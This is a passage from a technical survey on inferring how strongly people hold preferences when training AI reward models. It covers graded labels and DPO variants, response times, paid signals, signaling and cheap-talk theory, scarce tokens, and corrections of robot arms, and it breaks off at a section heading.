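−Z · log σ(d) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−d)

For Z = 0.75, this loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1, so training narrows larger gaps and widens smaller ones. A tie has Z = 0.5, so training moves the gap towards zero. The top grade has Z = 1, which gives the ordinary loss, so the strongest preferences carry no more information than a plain label.

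Liu and colleagues proved that finer labels make a reward model less prone to fit noise, provided that the labels match, on average, the true share of people who prefer each output. To test this, they used a large reward model to calculate that share for each pair and simulated annotators who labelled the pairs using different numbers of grades. They then trained two smaller models on the labels. The table shows the smaller models' accuracy on RewardBench.

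| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing a third, middle grade. On pairs similar to the training data, all the label types did about equally well. But the simulated annotators gave unbiased labels by design, while real annotators would have to guess what other people think. Even a correct guess would measure agreement rather than the size of the difference. For example, an answer that only fixes an obvious typo would get the top grade because almost everyone would prefer it.

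### Comparing one preference with another

Annotators may find it easier to judge which of two preferences is stronger than to put a number on either. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking them for this comparison. An annotator who prefers A to B and C to D is also asked whether A's advantage over B is larger than C's over D. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so the answers can supply the information about strength that plain labels lack in the case of the nurse and the novelist. The nurse would call the preference for the safer dose stronger, and the novelist the preference for the better story.

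The method takes the reward gap that the model currently predicts for the weaker preference and uses it as a margin for the stronger one. Suppose the nurse's reward model predicts a gap of 2 for the dose and 1.5 for the story. The loss is −log σ(2 − 1.5), or 0.47, and training reduces it by widening the gap for the dose. The method holds the story's gap fixed, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by making the model prefer the worse story. It also caps the margin to keep training stable.

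Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the answers. They used the differences in scores to decide which of two preferences was stronger, then discarded the scores and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these comparisons. A separate reward model scored its answers above those of ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time. Using the score differences directly as margins gave 61.3%, and using them as weights gave 53.7%. In a second test, GPT-4.1 compared the preferences in a set of 5,000 pairs. The new method won 62.2% of the time, and margins from the scores won 56.9%.

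The trained models still estimated strength poorly. The correlation between the model's reward gaps and the score differences rose from 0.29 with ordinary DPO to 0.36 in the first test, and from 0.12 to 0.14 in the second. Another variant, which matched every preference with the same number of weaker ones, raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 71% to 80%. But accuracy was slightly higher still when the researchers replaced the comparisons of strength with random ones, so the improvement probably came from the choice of pairs and not from information about strength. The experiments did not include human annotators, who might struggle to say whether a better poem is a bigger improvement than better code.

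### Separating strength from noise

Strong grades may be less reliable on some prompts than on others, for example when the request is unclear. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, from September 2026, describes a version of DPO that uses the grade as a margin and learns a separate noise scale, q, for each prompt. In the main version, the loss is −log σ((d − m) / q), where d is the gap and m is the margin. With a gap of 1 and a margin of 3, the pull is about 2.0 when q is 0.5 and about 0.4 when q is 2, so the same grade has about five times as much influence on the less noisy prompt. The margin doesn't change with q, so the method is at least an attempt to separate the size of a preference from confidence in it.

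Estimating the noise is difficult because most prompts have only one pair of answers, and a single comparison isn't enough to estimate both the gap and the noise. The researchers divided the prompts into five groups and trained five preliminary models, each on four of the groups. They compared each model's reward gaps on the remaining group with the annotators' grades, then trained a small network to predict q from features of the prompt. They caution that q may reflect the preliminary models' mistakes as well as the annotators' uncertainty.

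The researchers trained the method on human grades from HelpSteer3 and had a reward model judge the results on 800 prompts. Their best version also adjusted for answer length. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it won 65.3% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, counting ties as half a win. The same version with a constant noise scale won 56.6%, so learning q accounted for more than half of the advantage. Using margins without the length adjustment or the learned q won 54.8%, and 50.6% with a 1-billion-parameter model. SimPO, which adjusts for length but ignores grades, won 58.9% with the larger model. Each figure comes from a single training run. The results suggest that grades can help, but that treating every "much better" as equally reliable loses much of the benefit.

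### ResponseRank

Response times could reveal the strength of a preference without an extra question. Choices alone can't separate strength from the care a person takes in deciding. In the threshold model of choice, halving the strength and doubling the care leaves the choice probabilities unchanged but makes a decision take four times as long on average. Real response times also depend on reading speed, answer length and interruptions.

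Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to use such signals without assuming an exact relationship between time and strength. It works in four steps:

1. Group the comparisons by annotator, so that a slow reader's times are never set against a fast reader's.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from the fastest choice to the slowest, on the assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences.
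3. Add an anchor, an imaginary comparison with a strength of zero, at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings.

The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top down. At each step, the chance that a particular comparison comes next is e^d, where d is its reward gap, divided by the sum of e^d for everything not yet placed. Suppose an annotator chooses the safer dose in two seconds and the better story in six, and the reward model predicts gaps of 1 for the dose and 0.5 for the story. The observed ranking is dose, story, anchor, and its probability is

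e^1 / (e^1 + e^0.5 + e^0) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0) ≈ 0.51 × 0.62 ≈ 0.32

If the reward model swapped the two gaps, the probability would be only 0.22, so training favors a larger gap for the faster choice. The anchor keeps the sign of each gap right, because a comparison with a negative gap would tend to rank below the anchor. With one comparison and the anchor, the formula becomes e^d / (e^d + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry model, so a developer can mix timed and untimed labels.

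ResponseRank uses only the order of the response times, so an annotator who takes twice as long over everything produces the same rankings. The method also works with other signals, such as grades or agreement. In simulations where stronger preferences produced faster choices, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary training.

The results on real labels were more mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers and four people labeled each pair. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, and averaged the results over 30 training runs.

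| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Agreement among four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant (p = 0.414) |
| Response time | Poor; not a useful signal in this dataset |

Response times may have failed to indicate preference strength in MultiPref because annotators also had to grade their preferences, judge each answer on several qualities and justify their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work lengthened the times and hid any link with strength. They suggest repeating the test on data from a simpler task.

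Stated strength had only two levels, and ResponseRank can rank two comparisons only if their grades differ. One grade was also much more common than the other, so many comparisons had no differently graded comparison to be ranked against. The researchers add that people's reports of how strongly they prefer an output are noisy. A scale with more levels would have allowed many more rankings, so the small gain is weak evidence against graded labels in general.

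Agreement was the cleanest signal, and with it ResponseRank matched ordinary training using about 30% fewer pairs. That figure counts pairs, not labels. Measuring agreement adds no work to each annotator's task, but the developer has to pay several people to label each pair.

The gain from using agreement may also not have come from preference strength. Ranking unanimous pairs above split ones gives reliable labels more influence, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that strength signals can help by reducing the influence of noisy labels. That effect alone could improve the score on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model picks the right answer. A ranking by agreement would also put the proofreaders' typing error above the pharmacists' drug dose.

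In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of differences, and found that ResponseRank improved it. The same correlation for real labels would settle the question, but calculating it exactly would require knowing people's true values.

### How far can grades be trusted?

People use rating scales differently. Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who agree on which answer is better may still give inconsistent scores. In Nvidia's data, agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues raised agreement to 0.88 by keeping the three most similar grades for each pair, then dropping pairs whose grades were still far apart or averaged close to zero.

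This cleaning removes careless grades, but it can also remove strong minority preferences. If three annotators mark one answer "slightly better" and a fourth marks the other answer "much better", the procedure discards the fourth annotator's grade. That annotator may have misread the question, or may be the only one who noticed a dangerous error.

ResponseRank ranks each annotator's grades separately, which avoids assuming that everyone means the same thing by "much". But it also gives someone who finds every pair nearly equal as many top-ranked preferences as someone who cares a lot. Giving annotators equal influence may be fair, but it doesn't measure how much they care. Annotators also give up nothing when they assign a high grade, so they can exaggerate if they want more influence over the model.

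Another objection is that annotators may not have stable preferences to report. Nvidia's annotators could not call two valid answers equally good, so they had to choose one even if they had no preference. They favored the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the imbalance was especially marked among slight preferences, at 18.5% to 14.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that annotators may favor whatever they read last. If annotators do favor what they read last, some "slightly better" labels reflect only the order of the answers.

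Other results suggest that the preferences were not just noise. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The strength of preference also correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But annotators rated the answers just before comparing them and may have wanted to be consistent. A better test would be to show people the same pair again some weeks later and see whether they give the same grade.

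In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that preferences calculated from separate ratings were less useful than direct comparisons for training Bradley-Terry models. They suspect that annotators have different standards in mind when they rate answers one at a time.

The wording of a scale can change what its grades measure. On Llama 2's scale, the pharmacist who was unsure about a high-stakes dose could choose "significantly better" because of the stakes or "negligibly better / unsure" because of the doubt. Llama 3's lowest grade was "marginally better", with no mention of being unsure, so the pharmacist might choose a higher one. Liu and colleagues propose a guideline under which a pharmacist who expects about 70% of people to agree would choose "slightly better", however much harm the wrong dose would do.

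## What does paying to send a signal reveal in theory?

An annotator can mark every preference "much better" for free. Someone who has to pay to register a preference must weigh it against whatever else the money could buy, so the decision to pay reveals something about how strong the preference is. How much it reveals depends on how the price is set, what the payment buys, and whether the person is also trying to influence whoever sees the payment.

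### One person facing a price

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about a drug dose. She can have the worse of two answers for free or pay a small price for the better one. She pays at 10 cents and at 50 cents but declines at $1. If her choices are consistent, her willingness to pay (WTP), the most she would give up to get the better answer instead of the worse one, is at least 50 cents and less than $1.

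The difference in value between the two answers is v, the price is c dollars, and λ is the value the nurse would get from spending one more dollar on something else. She gives up λc in value by paying c, so she pays if v is greater than λc. Her WTP is therefore v/λ. A pairwise label is the special case in which the price is zero, so it shows only that v is positive.

Real people are not perfectly consistent. Adding noise gives a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a price in it:

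P(pay) = 1 / (1 + e^−((v − λc) / s))

Here s is the amount of noise in her choices. Suppose her true WTP is 75 cents, λ is 1 per dollar and s is 0.25. She then pays about 93% of the time at 10 cents, 73% at 50 cents and 27% at $1. If she pays at 10 and 50 cents and refuses at $1, the refusal alone doesn't prove that her WTP is below $1, but the three decisions together narrow it down. Someone with a WTP of 75 cents would make those three choices about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for someone with a WTP of 30 cents and 12% for someone with a WTP of $1.50.

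Prices also help distinguish a strong preference from a careful decision, which free choices can't do. If the nurse takes more care and s falls by half, she pays 88% of the time at 50 cents and 12% at $1. Her choices are more consistent, but she is still equally likely to pay or decline at 75 cents. A developer can vary the price to look for that point of indifference, where the amount of noise doesn't change the odds, as long as the nurse takes the same care at every price.

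Charging a price also makes large differences measurable. At a price of $1, most people would probably pay to correct a medical error but not a spelling mistake, although people choose either correction nearly every time when the comparison is free. If an improvement is worth 100 units to the nurse and each unit is worth a dollar, she will pay about half the time at a price of $100.

How much someone will pay depends on both the size of the difference they see and their confidence in it. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit to both the proofreader and the pharmacist from the earlier example, and both judge by expected gains. The proofreader, who is nearly certain about a typing error, will pay just under 20 cents. The pharmacist, who is less sure about a drug dose, will pay up to $40. Ranking by payment therefore puts the dose first, unlike ranking by the Bradley-Terry model. But the developer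 can't tell from the $40 alone whether the pharmacist is unsure about a large difference or certain about a smaller one.

### What a dollar is worth to the payer

If we multiply v, λ and s by the same number, the formula gives the same probabilities, so we can learn only the ratio v/λ from payments. A nurse with a v of 0.75 and a λ of 1 behaves exactly like a colleague with a v of 3, a λ of 4 and four times the noise. Both have a WTP of 75 cents, although on a common scale the colleague would care four times as much about both the answer and money.

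This matters little when we compare one person's preferences with each other. If the nurse would pay $10 for a safer dose and 10 cents for a better story, the dose matters about 100 times as much to her, whatever her λ is. Prices therefore give her preferences on different prompts a common unit, which pairwise labels lack. The amounts must be small compared with her income, because λ changes as people get richer or poorer. The economist Irving Fisher called λ the "want-for-one-more dollar" in *A Statistical Method for Measuring ‘Marginal Utility’* (1927) and tried to derive from statistics how it falls as income rises.

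Vickrey (1945), in *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, judged that earlier attempts to measure marginal utility from budgets, prices and demand curves had failed, and proposed using gambles instead. For example, if someone is indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, the first $40 must be worth as much to them as the next $60. On average, each dollar of that $60 is worth a third less to them than each dollar of the first $40. Vickrey's method can show how λ changes for one person, though he expected serious difficulties in applying it to real data. Like any method based on one person's gambles, it can't show whether a dollar is worth more to the nurse than to her colleague.

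### Why one price is not enough

If the price is always 50 cents, someone who would pay up to 51 cents and someone who would pay up to $500 leave the same record. A fixed price yields another yes-or-no label, with the dividing line at 50 cents instead of zero. This label can still help the developer tell some users apart. A nurse who would pay up to $10 for the dose and 10 cents for the story would pay only for the dose, and a novelist with the opposite values would pay only for the story. But if the nurse would pay up to $10 for the dose and $1 for the story, she would pay both times, and the developer would not learn which mattered more to her.

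Developers can learn more from yes-or-no decisions by varying the price. If a consistent person's willingness to pay is between zero and $1.28, seven decisions are enough to find it to within a cent, because each well-chosen price halves the remaining range.

Another option is to ask each person only once but give different people different prices. In the earlier example, 80 people in 100 prefer one answer by 1 unit and the other 20 prefer the alternative by 10. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit to everyone, and each person labels the pair and says whether they will pay a random price between zero and $10 for their preferred answer. The 80 pay only when the price is below $1, while the 20 pay at any price in the range. The average WTP for each answer is the area under the curve that relates the price to the share of people who pay for that answer. This is 0.8 × $1 = 80 cents for the first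 answer and 0.2 × $10 = $2 for the alternative, which puts the alternative ahead by $1.20 per person. The developer needs many people, since only about eight of the 80 would face a price below $1, and the conclusion depends on the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

Letting people name an amount would be quicker, but they need a reason to name the right one. If they only report their willingness to pay (WTP), it is called "stated" WTP, and they can exaggerate without paying more. If they have to pay whatever they name, they will name less than the improvement is worth to them, because paying its full value would leave them no better off.

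Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring utility by a single‐response sequential method*, gave their names to a procedure that avoids both problems. The version for buyers has three steps:

1. The person bids the most they would pay for the improvement.
2. A computer draws a price at random, without regard to the bid.
3. If the price is no higher than the bid, the person gets the improvement and pays the price drawn, not the bid. Otherwise they pay nothing and go without.

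Suppose the better answer is worth 75 cents to the nurse, and the computer is equally likely to draw 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 cents. The table shows her gain in cents from three possible bids.

| Price drawn | Bid of 50 | Bid of 75 | Bid of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 40 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 60 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 18 | 21 | 20 |

If she bids 50, she misses the chance to buy at 60, and if she bids 90, she may have to pay 80 for something worth 75 to her. The same reasoning works for any value and any set of prices. Her bid decides whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best to bid her true value, which lets her buy at every price below it and at none above it. A false bid changes the outcome only when the price falls between the bid and her true value, and then it makes her worse off. If she had to pay her own bid,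 she would do best to bid 40, for an average gain of 14 cents, and the developer would underestimate her preference by almost half.

Economists call a WTP "incentivized" when real payment can follow, as it can here. The incentive to bid accurately is weak when errors are small. If prices are spread evenly from zero to $1, bidding 10 cents too high or too low costs the nurse half a cent on average, so careless bidding is one likely source of error in measured WTP.

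She must also believe that she will get what she bids for, and her bid measures the value of that thing alone. A bid for a better answer today reflects what today's answer is worth. Suppose instead the payment buys a label in a training set, and the label has one chance in 1,000 of changing how the model behaves. Someone who would pay $100 to make that change for certain should bid 10 cents. A developer who took the 10 cents as the value of the change would underestimate it by a factor of 1,000.

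### Paying to persuade

If a developer gives extra weight to paid feedback, people can pay to look as if they care. Economists study such situations as signaling games. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines these as games in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and chooses a signal, and the receiver responds to it. An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which neither side can do better by changing only its own actions. It is "separating" if senders with different information send different signals, and "pooling" if they all send the same one, so the receiver learns nothing from the signal.

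The classic example comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). Employers can't see how productive applicants are, but they can see how much education they have. Half of the applicants, say, would produce 1 unit for the employer, and the other half would produce 2. Education adds nothing to productivity in the example. Each unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, perhaps because the more productive ones find studying easier.

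Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they get without it. A more productive applicant would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive applicants therefore get the education, so the employers' beliefs are correct. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works the same way.

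Spence calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs less for people with more of the hidden quality. Without that difference in cost, everyone would respond to the same wages in the same way. Everyone may even pay for a signal that conveys no information. Suppose employers assume that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is less productive, and pay everyone else the average of 1.5. Both groups will then get exactly 0.4 units. The less productive applicants keep 1.1 after the cost of education, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it. This equilibrium exists even if education costs everyone the same.

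The example also doesn't support the idea that a more expensive signal is more informative. Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 units doesn't improve the sorting, but it lowers what the more productive applicants keep from 1.45 to 1.05. All applicants would be better off if nobody could signal, because everyone would then earn 1.5. Differing costs don't guarantee separation either. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not reliably deter the less productive applicants, and three would be too expensive for the others. Similarly, a developer who charges a fixed fee for feedback could set it too low or too high.

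Sobel calls the general requirement the "single-crossing condition". If one sender is just willing to pay more for a better response, any sender with more of the hidden quality must strictly prefer to pay. The condition can hold because the signal costs those senders less, as in Spence's example, or because they gain more from the response.

With paid feedback, people would usually differ in how much they gain from sending the signal. Suppose that a developer changes a model's answer whenever someone pays a $2 fee, and that the change is worth $3 to people who care a lot and $1 to people who care a little. Only the people who care a lot would pay. But someone who cares a little would also pay if a dollar mattered only a fifth as much to them, because they would then be willing to pay up to $5. So would a company that expects to earn $5 if the model recommends its product. Payment shows that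 the change is worth at least $2 to the person or company paying. It doesn't show that the change is an improvement, and it reveals strength of preference on a common scale only if money is worth the same to everyone.

### Are signals honest because they are wasteful?

Biologists have a similar theory, which many people cite for the idea that cost makes a signal honest. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail makes him less likely to survive, so surviving with it proves his quality to females. Zahavi later extended this "handicap principle" to all signals between animals. Many biologists were skeptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which males advertise their quality honestly, and concluded that it vindicated Zahavi.

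Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that it did not. In Grafen's model, an increase in advertising costs a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Spence made the same assumption, and Penn and Számadó consider the two models virtually identical. Males stay honest because a low-quality male would lose more by exaggerating than he would gain. Grafen's equations concern only the cost of advertising a little more. Later models have shown that the cost honest males actually incur is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Grafen derived the result that honest signals must be costly by assuming that the worst males incur no cost, which ruled out cases where the others incur none either.

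A signal can therefore be free for those who use it honestly. Penn and Számadó describe a model by Magnus Enquist in which two animals compete for food and each gives one of two free signals, "strong" or "weak". A weak animal that signals strength may scare off other weak animals, but it may also end up fighting a strong one. If the expected harm from such fights is greater than the expected gain from scaring off weak rivals, weak animals signal honestly even though both signals are free.

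Developers could use the same principle for claims they can check. Suppose an annotator would gain 50 cents by falsely reporting a dangerous error. If the developer checks one report in ten and charges $10 for a false one, lying costs $1 on average, and honest annotators pay nothing. This works for reports that an answer contains a dosing error, but not for reports of how much somebody cares about the error, which the developer can't check.

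In 1977 Zahavi proposed a second explanation, that males adjust their displays to what they can sustain. Penn and Számadó accept this explanation and argue that Grafen's model supports it rather than the first, so the dispute is partly about what to call a correct model. The difference still matters for designing feedback systems, because it means that making people waste money or effort does not in itself make their feedback more truthful.

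Signals may also end up only partly honest. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) simulated the evolution of a game in which one animal may ask another for help. The simulated animals were unlikely to reach fully honest, costly signaling and far more likely to reach a "hybrid" equilibrium, in which the signal is less costly, some animals ask for help they don't need, and the others sometimes ignore requests. If people learn to use paid feedback in a similar way, a low fee would make it more informative but not fully reliable.

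### When free messages are informative

Economists call messages that cost nothing and commit the sender to nothing "cheap talk". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such messages can still carry information if the sender and receiver want similar things, but that a sender who wants something slightly different will be vague.

In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version that we can apply to graded labels. Suppose the strength of an annotator's preference is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer wants to give the preference an influence equal to its strength. The annotator wants its influence to be a little greater, by a fixed amount b. Reporting exact strengths can't be an equilibrium, because if the developer believed the reports, the annotator would add b to each one.

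Annotators can still have good reason to report honestly if the grades are few and broad. Suppose b = 0.1 and there are two grades, "slightly better" for strengths below 0.3 and "much better" for the rest. The developer gives each grade an influence equal to the average strength of the preferences it covers, which is 0.15 for the lower grade and 0.65 for the upper one. An annotator with a strength of 0.3 would like an influence of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so they are indifferent between the grades. Anyone with a weaker preference would rather choose "slightly better", because the upper grade would overshoot the influence they want by too much, and anyone with a stronger one would rather choose "much better".

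In general, each grade has to cover a range 4b wider than the grade below it, which limits how many grades fit between 0 and 1.

| Extra influence wanted (b) | Most grades possible | Strengths covered by the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 |

As annotators want more extra influence, free grades become less informative, and with b at 0.25 or more they carry no information at all. The top grade is always the widest, so free grades are vaguest about the strongest preferences, for which developers most need a measurement. Even when informative grades are possible, there is another equilibrium in which the developer ignores the grades and the annotators have no reason to choose them carefully. (The original proof contained an error, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected without changing the theorem.)

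People seem to be more honest than this model predicts. Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* tested it in a laboratory. As predicted, senders conveyed less information when their interests were further from the receivers', but their messages were consistently more informative than the model predicts. Free grades may therefore work better in practice than in the table, especially if annotators have little to gain from exaggerating.

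Free messages can also be informative when the sender simply wants as much as possible, provided the messages concern more than one thing. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it is. The buyer would ignore praise of both goods, but has no reason to distrust a statement about which is better. The better good has an expected value of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a good chosen at random, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when the seller says which is better.

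An annotator who wants to influence the model as much as possible might mark every preference "much better". Chittepu and colleagues propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. The same annotator could answer that question honestly if the total influence is the same either way, because a lie would only move influence to the preference that matters less to them. Wolitzky doubts that the seller would stay honest if the example changed slightly, because the seller doesn't care which good the buyer takes. But the annotator cares which preference gets the influence, and so has a reason to be truthful.

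### Scarce tokens

A developer can force such comparisons without charging money by giving each person a few tokens to attach to the preferences that matter most to them. A token used on one preference can't be used on another. Someone with two tokens and ten preferences should use them where they will do the most good, which shows that those two uses are worth more to that person than the other eight. Because everyone gets the same number of tokens, wealth doesn't matter. But a person who cares a lot about everything and a person who cares little about anything will both use two tokens, so the tokens don't show who cares more.

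Lee and Niederle (2014), in *Propose with a rose?*, tested scarce tokens at two special events that a South Korean dating site ran with 613 participants. During the first five days, each person could ask up to ten others for a date and attach a "virtual rose" to some of the requests to show special interest. Everyone had at least two roses, and a randomly chosen 20% had eight. The roses were free, and recipients did not know how many a sender had. Recipients then had four days to accept or decline.

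Participants accepted 295 of 1,921 requests. A rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about 20%, after adjusting for differences between senders and between recipients. The raw differences were not statistically significant. Men accepted 23.6% of requests with roses and 19.7% of those without, while women accepted 12.9% with and 12.3% without.

People may have sent roses where they already expected to succeed, so Lee and Niederle also used the random allocation of extra roses to estimate the effect. This estimate was similar, at 4.1 points, but too uncertain to rule out zero. The extra roses appeared to help their owners. Among women, 33% of those with eight roses had at least one request accepted, compared with 22% of those with two. Among men who were regular members of the site, the figures were 42% and 31%.

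The effect depended on who received the rose. Lee and Niederle divided participants into three groups using the company's index of how desirable they were as partners. A rose made the most desirable recipients no more likely to accept a request, but it made those in the middle group 7.8 points more likely to accept. When the sender came from a higher group than the recipient, a rose added 12 to 16 points. This fits the idea that roses convey interest, because very desirable people can take interest for granted, while someone who gets a request from a person who seems more desirable may wonder whether it is serious. If roses had merely attracted attention, they should have worked at least as well on the most desirable people, who received the most requests.

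The experiment shows that recipients treated a scarce, free token as informative. It did not test whether they were right, because the researchers had no separate measure of how interested the senders were. It also can't show whether scarcer tokens are more convincing, since recipients couldn't tell whether a rose came from a set of two or a set of eight.

Many participants did not use the roses as the theory assumes. About 32% of men and 69% of women sent requests without roses while they still had some left. Unused roses were worth nothing after the event, so these people would have given up nothing by attaching one. Lee and Niederle also estimate that about 30% of roses went to highly desirable people who ignored them. They suggest that participants did not yet know how roses would affect their chances.

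Even skilled users might not spend tokens on their strongest preferences. The American Economic Association lets new economists on the job market send a signal to two employers. It advises them to pick employers that would probably interview them with a signal but not without one, rather than think of the two as their top choices. An annotator with a few tokens has the same reason to save them for close decisions. If the annotator expects everyone else to reject a dangerous answer, a token may be best spent on a minor point of style on which opinion is evenly split.

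## What can be inferred from corrections, edits and interventions that cost effort?

People often put effort into correcting AI systems without being asked. They rewrite a chatbot's draft, push a robot arm off its path or take over from a self-driving car. That effort can measure how strong their preference is, as spending money can. A consistent person makes a correction when they value the improvement more than they mind the effort, so correcting sets a lower bound on the strength of the preference, and not correcting sets an upper bound.

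Suppose a nurse spends four minutes rewriting one paragraph of a draft and leaves a clumsy sentence that would take 30 seconds to fix. We can infer that the new paragraph was worth more than four minutes to her and that a better sentence was worth less than 30 seconds. The second conclusion holds only if she read the sentence, noticed the problem and knew how to fix it. The first gives only a lower bound, as a single cash price does, and that bound may be far too low to be useful. Correcting a wrong drug dose, for example, might take only five seconds.

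The effort that goes into a correction has to be guessed from something observable, such as the force of a push or the number of words changed, whereas a developer who charges 50 cents knows the price. Most methods that learn from corrections either assume a value for effort or leave it out.

### Pushing a robot arm

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, consider a robot that carries a mug too high above a table, so that somebody pushes its arm down. They write the person's objective as

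reward = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is a list of features, such as the mug's height and tilt, and θ is the list of weights the person gives them. The force of the push is u, and λ sets the cost of effort. The robot knows the features but has to learn the weights while it works. When somebody pushes, the software bends the rest of the planned path in the direction of the push and assumes that the person wants the bent path. It then adjusts the weights, with α setting the speed of learning:

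new θ = old θ + α · (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

If the bent path keeps the mug closer to the table, closeness to the table gains weight, and the robot plans a new path.

This rule omits the effort penalty, λ. The researchers had to simplify the calculation to run it in real time, and the penalty drops out of the simplified version because it doesn't depend on θ. Suppose someone who lowers the mug by d centimeters gains θd and loses λd² to effort, so that the best choice of d is θ/2λ. With a fresh arm (λ = 1) and a weight of θ = 4, they lower the mug by 2 centimeters. With a tired arm (λ = 2), they would lower it that far only if the weight were 8. The rule makes the same adjustment in both cases.

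The adjustment grows with the distance the person moves the arm, regardless of how strongly they want the change. Someone who badly wants the mug 2 centimeters lower therefore changes the weights less than someone who mildly wants it 20 centimeters lower. The robot can still learn how features trade off within a task, because people keep pushing until the path suits them. But multiplying all the weights by ten would give the same path, so the method can't measure how much the whole task matters.

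Ten people tested the robot on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it low, and keeping it away from a laptop. The baseline robot yielded to a push and then returned to its original path. People pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the right one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the baseline, though they did not find it more predictable. The researchers had chosen the right path and shown it to the participants, so the study tested whether people could teach the robot a given behavior, which leaves open whether the robot could infer their own preferences.

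Even the direction of a correction can be unclear, since someone who pushes the robot's arm down may tilt the cup by accident. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues compared the original rule with one that adjusts only the feature that changed most. In a study with 12 people, the new rule learned better weights when both height and tilt needed correcting. When only height needed correcting, the new rule handled tilt better but height worse.

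### Choosing among unstated options

A push is one of many actions that can reveal what someone wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating all of them as choices from a set of options, even if nobody has listed the options. The chance that a person chooses option c is

P(c) = e^(β · r(c)) / the sum of e^(β · r(c′)) over every option c′

where r(c) is the expected reward of the robot behavior that the option stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. To apply the formula, a developer must decide what the options were and what each would make the robot do. For an off switch, the options are pressing it, which leaves the robot where it is, and doing nothing, which lets it carry on. The formula then becomes the Bradley-Terry model with the gap in reward multiplied by β. Pressing the switch amounts to a pairwise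 label that nobody asked for, and a single press reveals only a direction.

The formula also covers traces of past behavior. If a carpet on the shortest route across a room is spotless, people have probably been walking around it, and a robot should too.

The formula doesn't include effort, although the paper notes in a footnote that it could be added. Effort would then lower the chance of pressing the switch just as a price lowers the chance of paying. If switching off gains 2 and the effort of reaching the switch takes away 2, the person presses it half the time. A developer who ignored the effort would conclude that switching off gained nothing. In general, ignoring effort makes the estimate too low by exactly the amount of the effort. If the effort were always the same, the estimates would stay in the right order, but one switch may be within reach and another across the room.

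Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of feedback type is informative. They simulated a robot crossing a grid with lava, and a person who could either correct its path or turn it off. If the person turns the robot off when they could have corrected it, avoiding the lava probably matters more to them than reaching the goal. Robots that took this into account learned better rewards, and the advantage grew as the simulated person chose more carefully. When the person chose at random, a robot that assumed they chose carefully made large errors. The robot could make similar errors if effort affects the choice, since someone may turn it off only because that is easier than correcting its path.

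### Rewriting a draft

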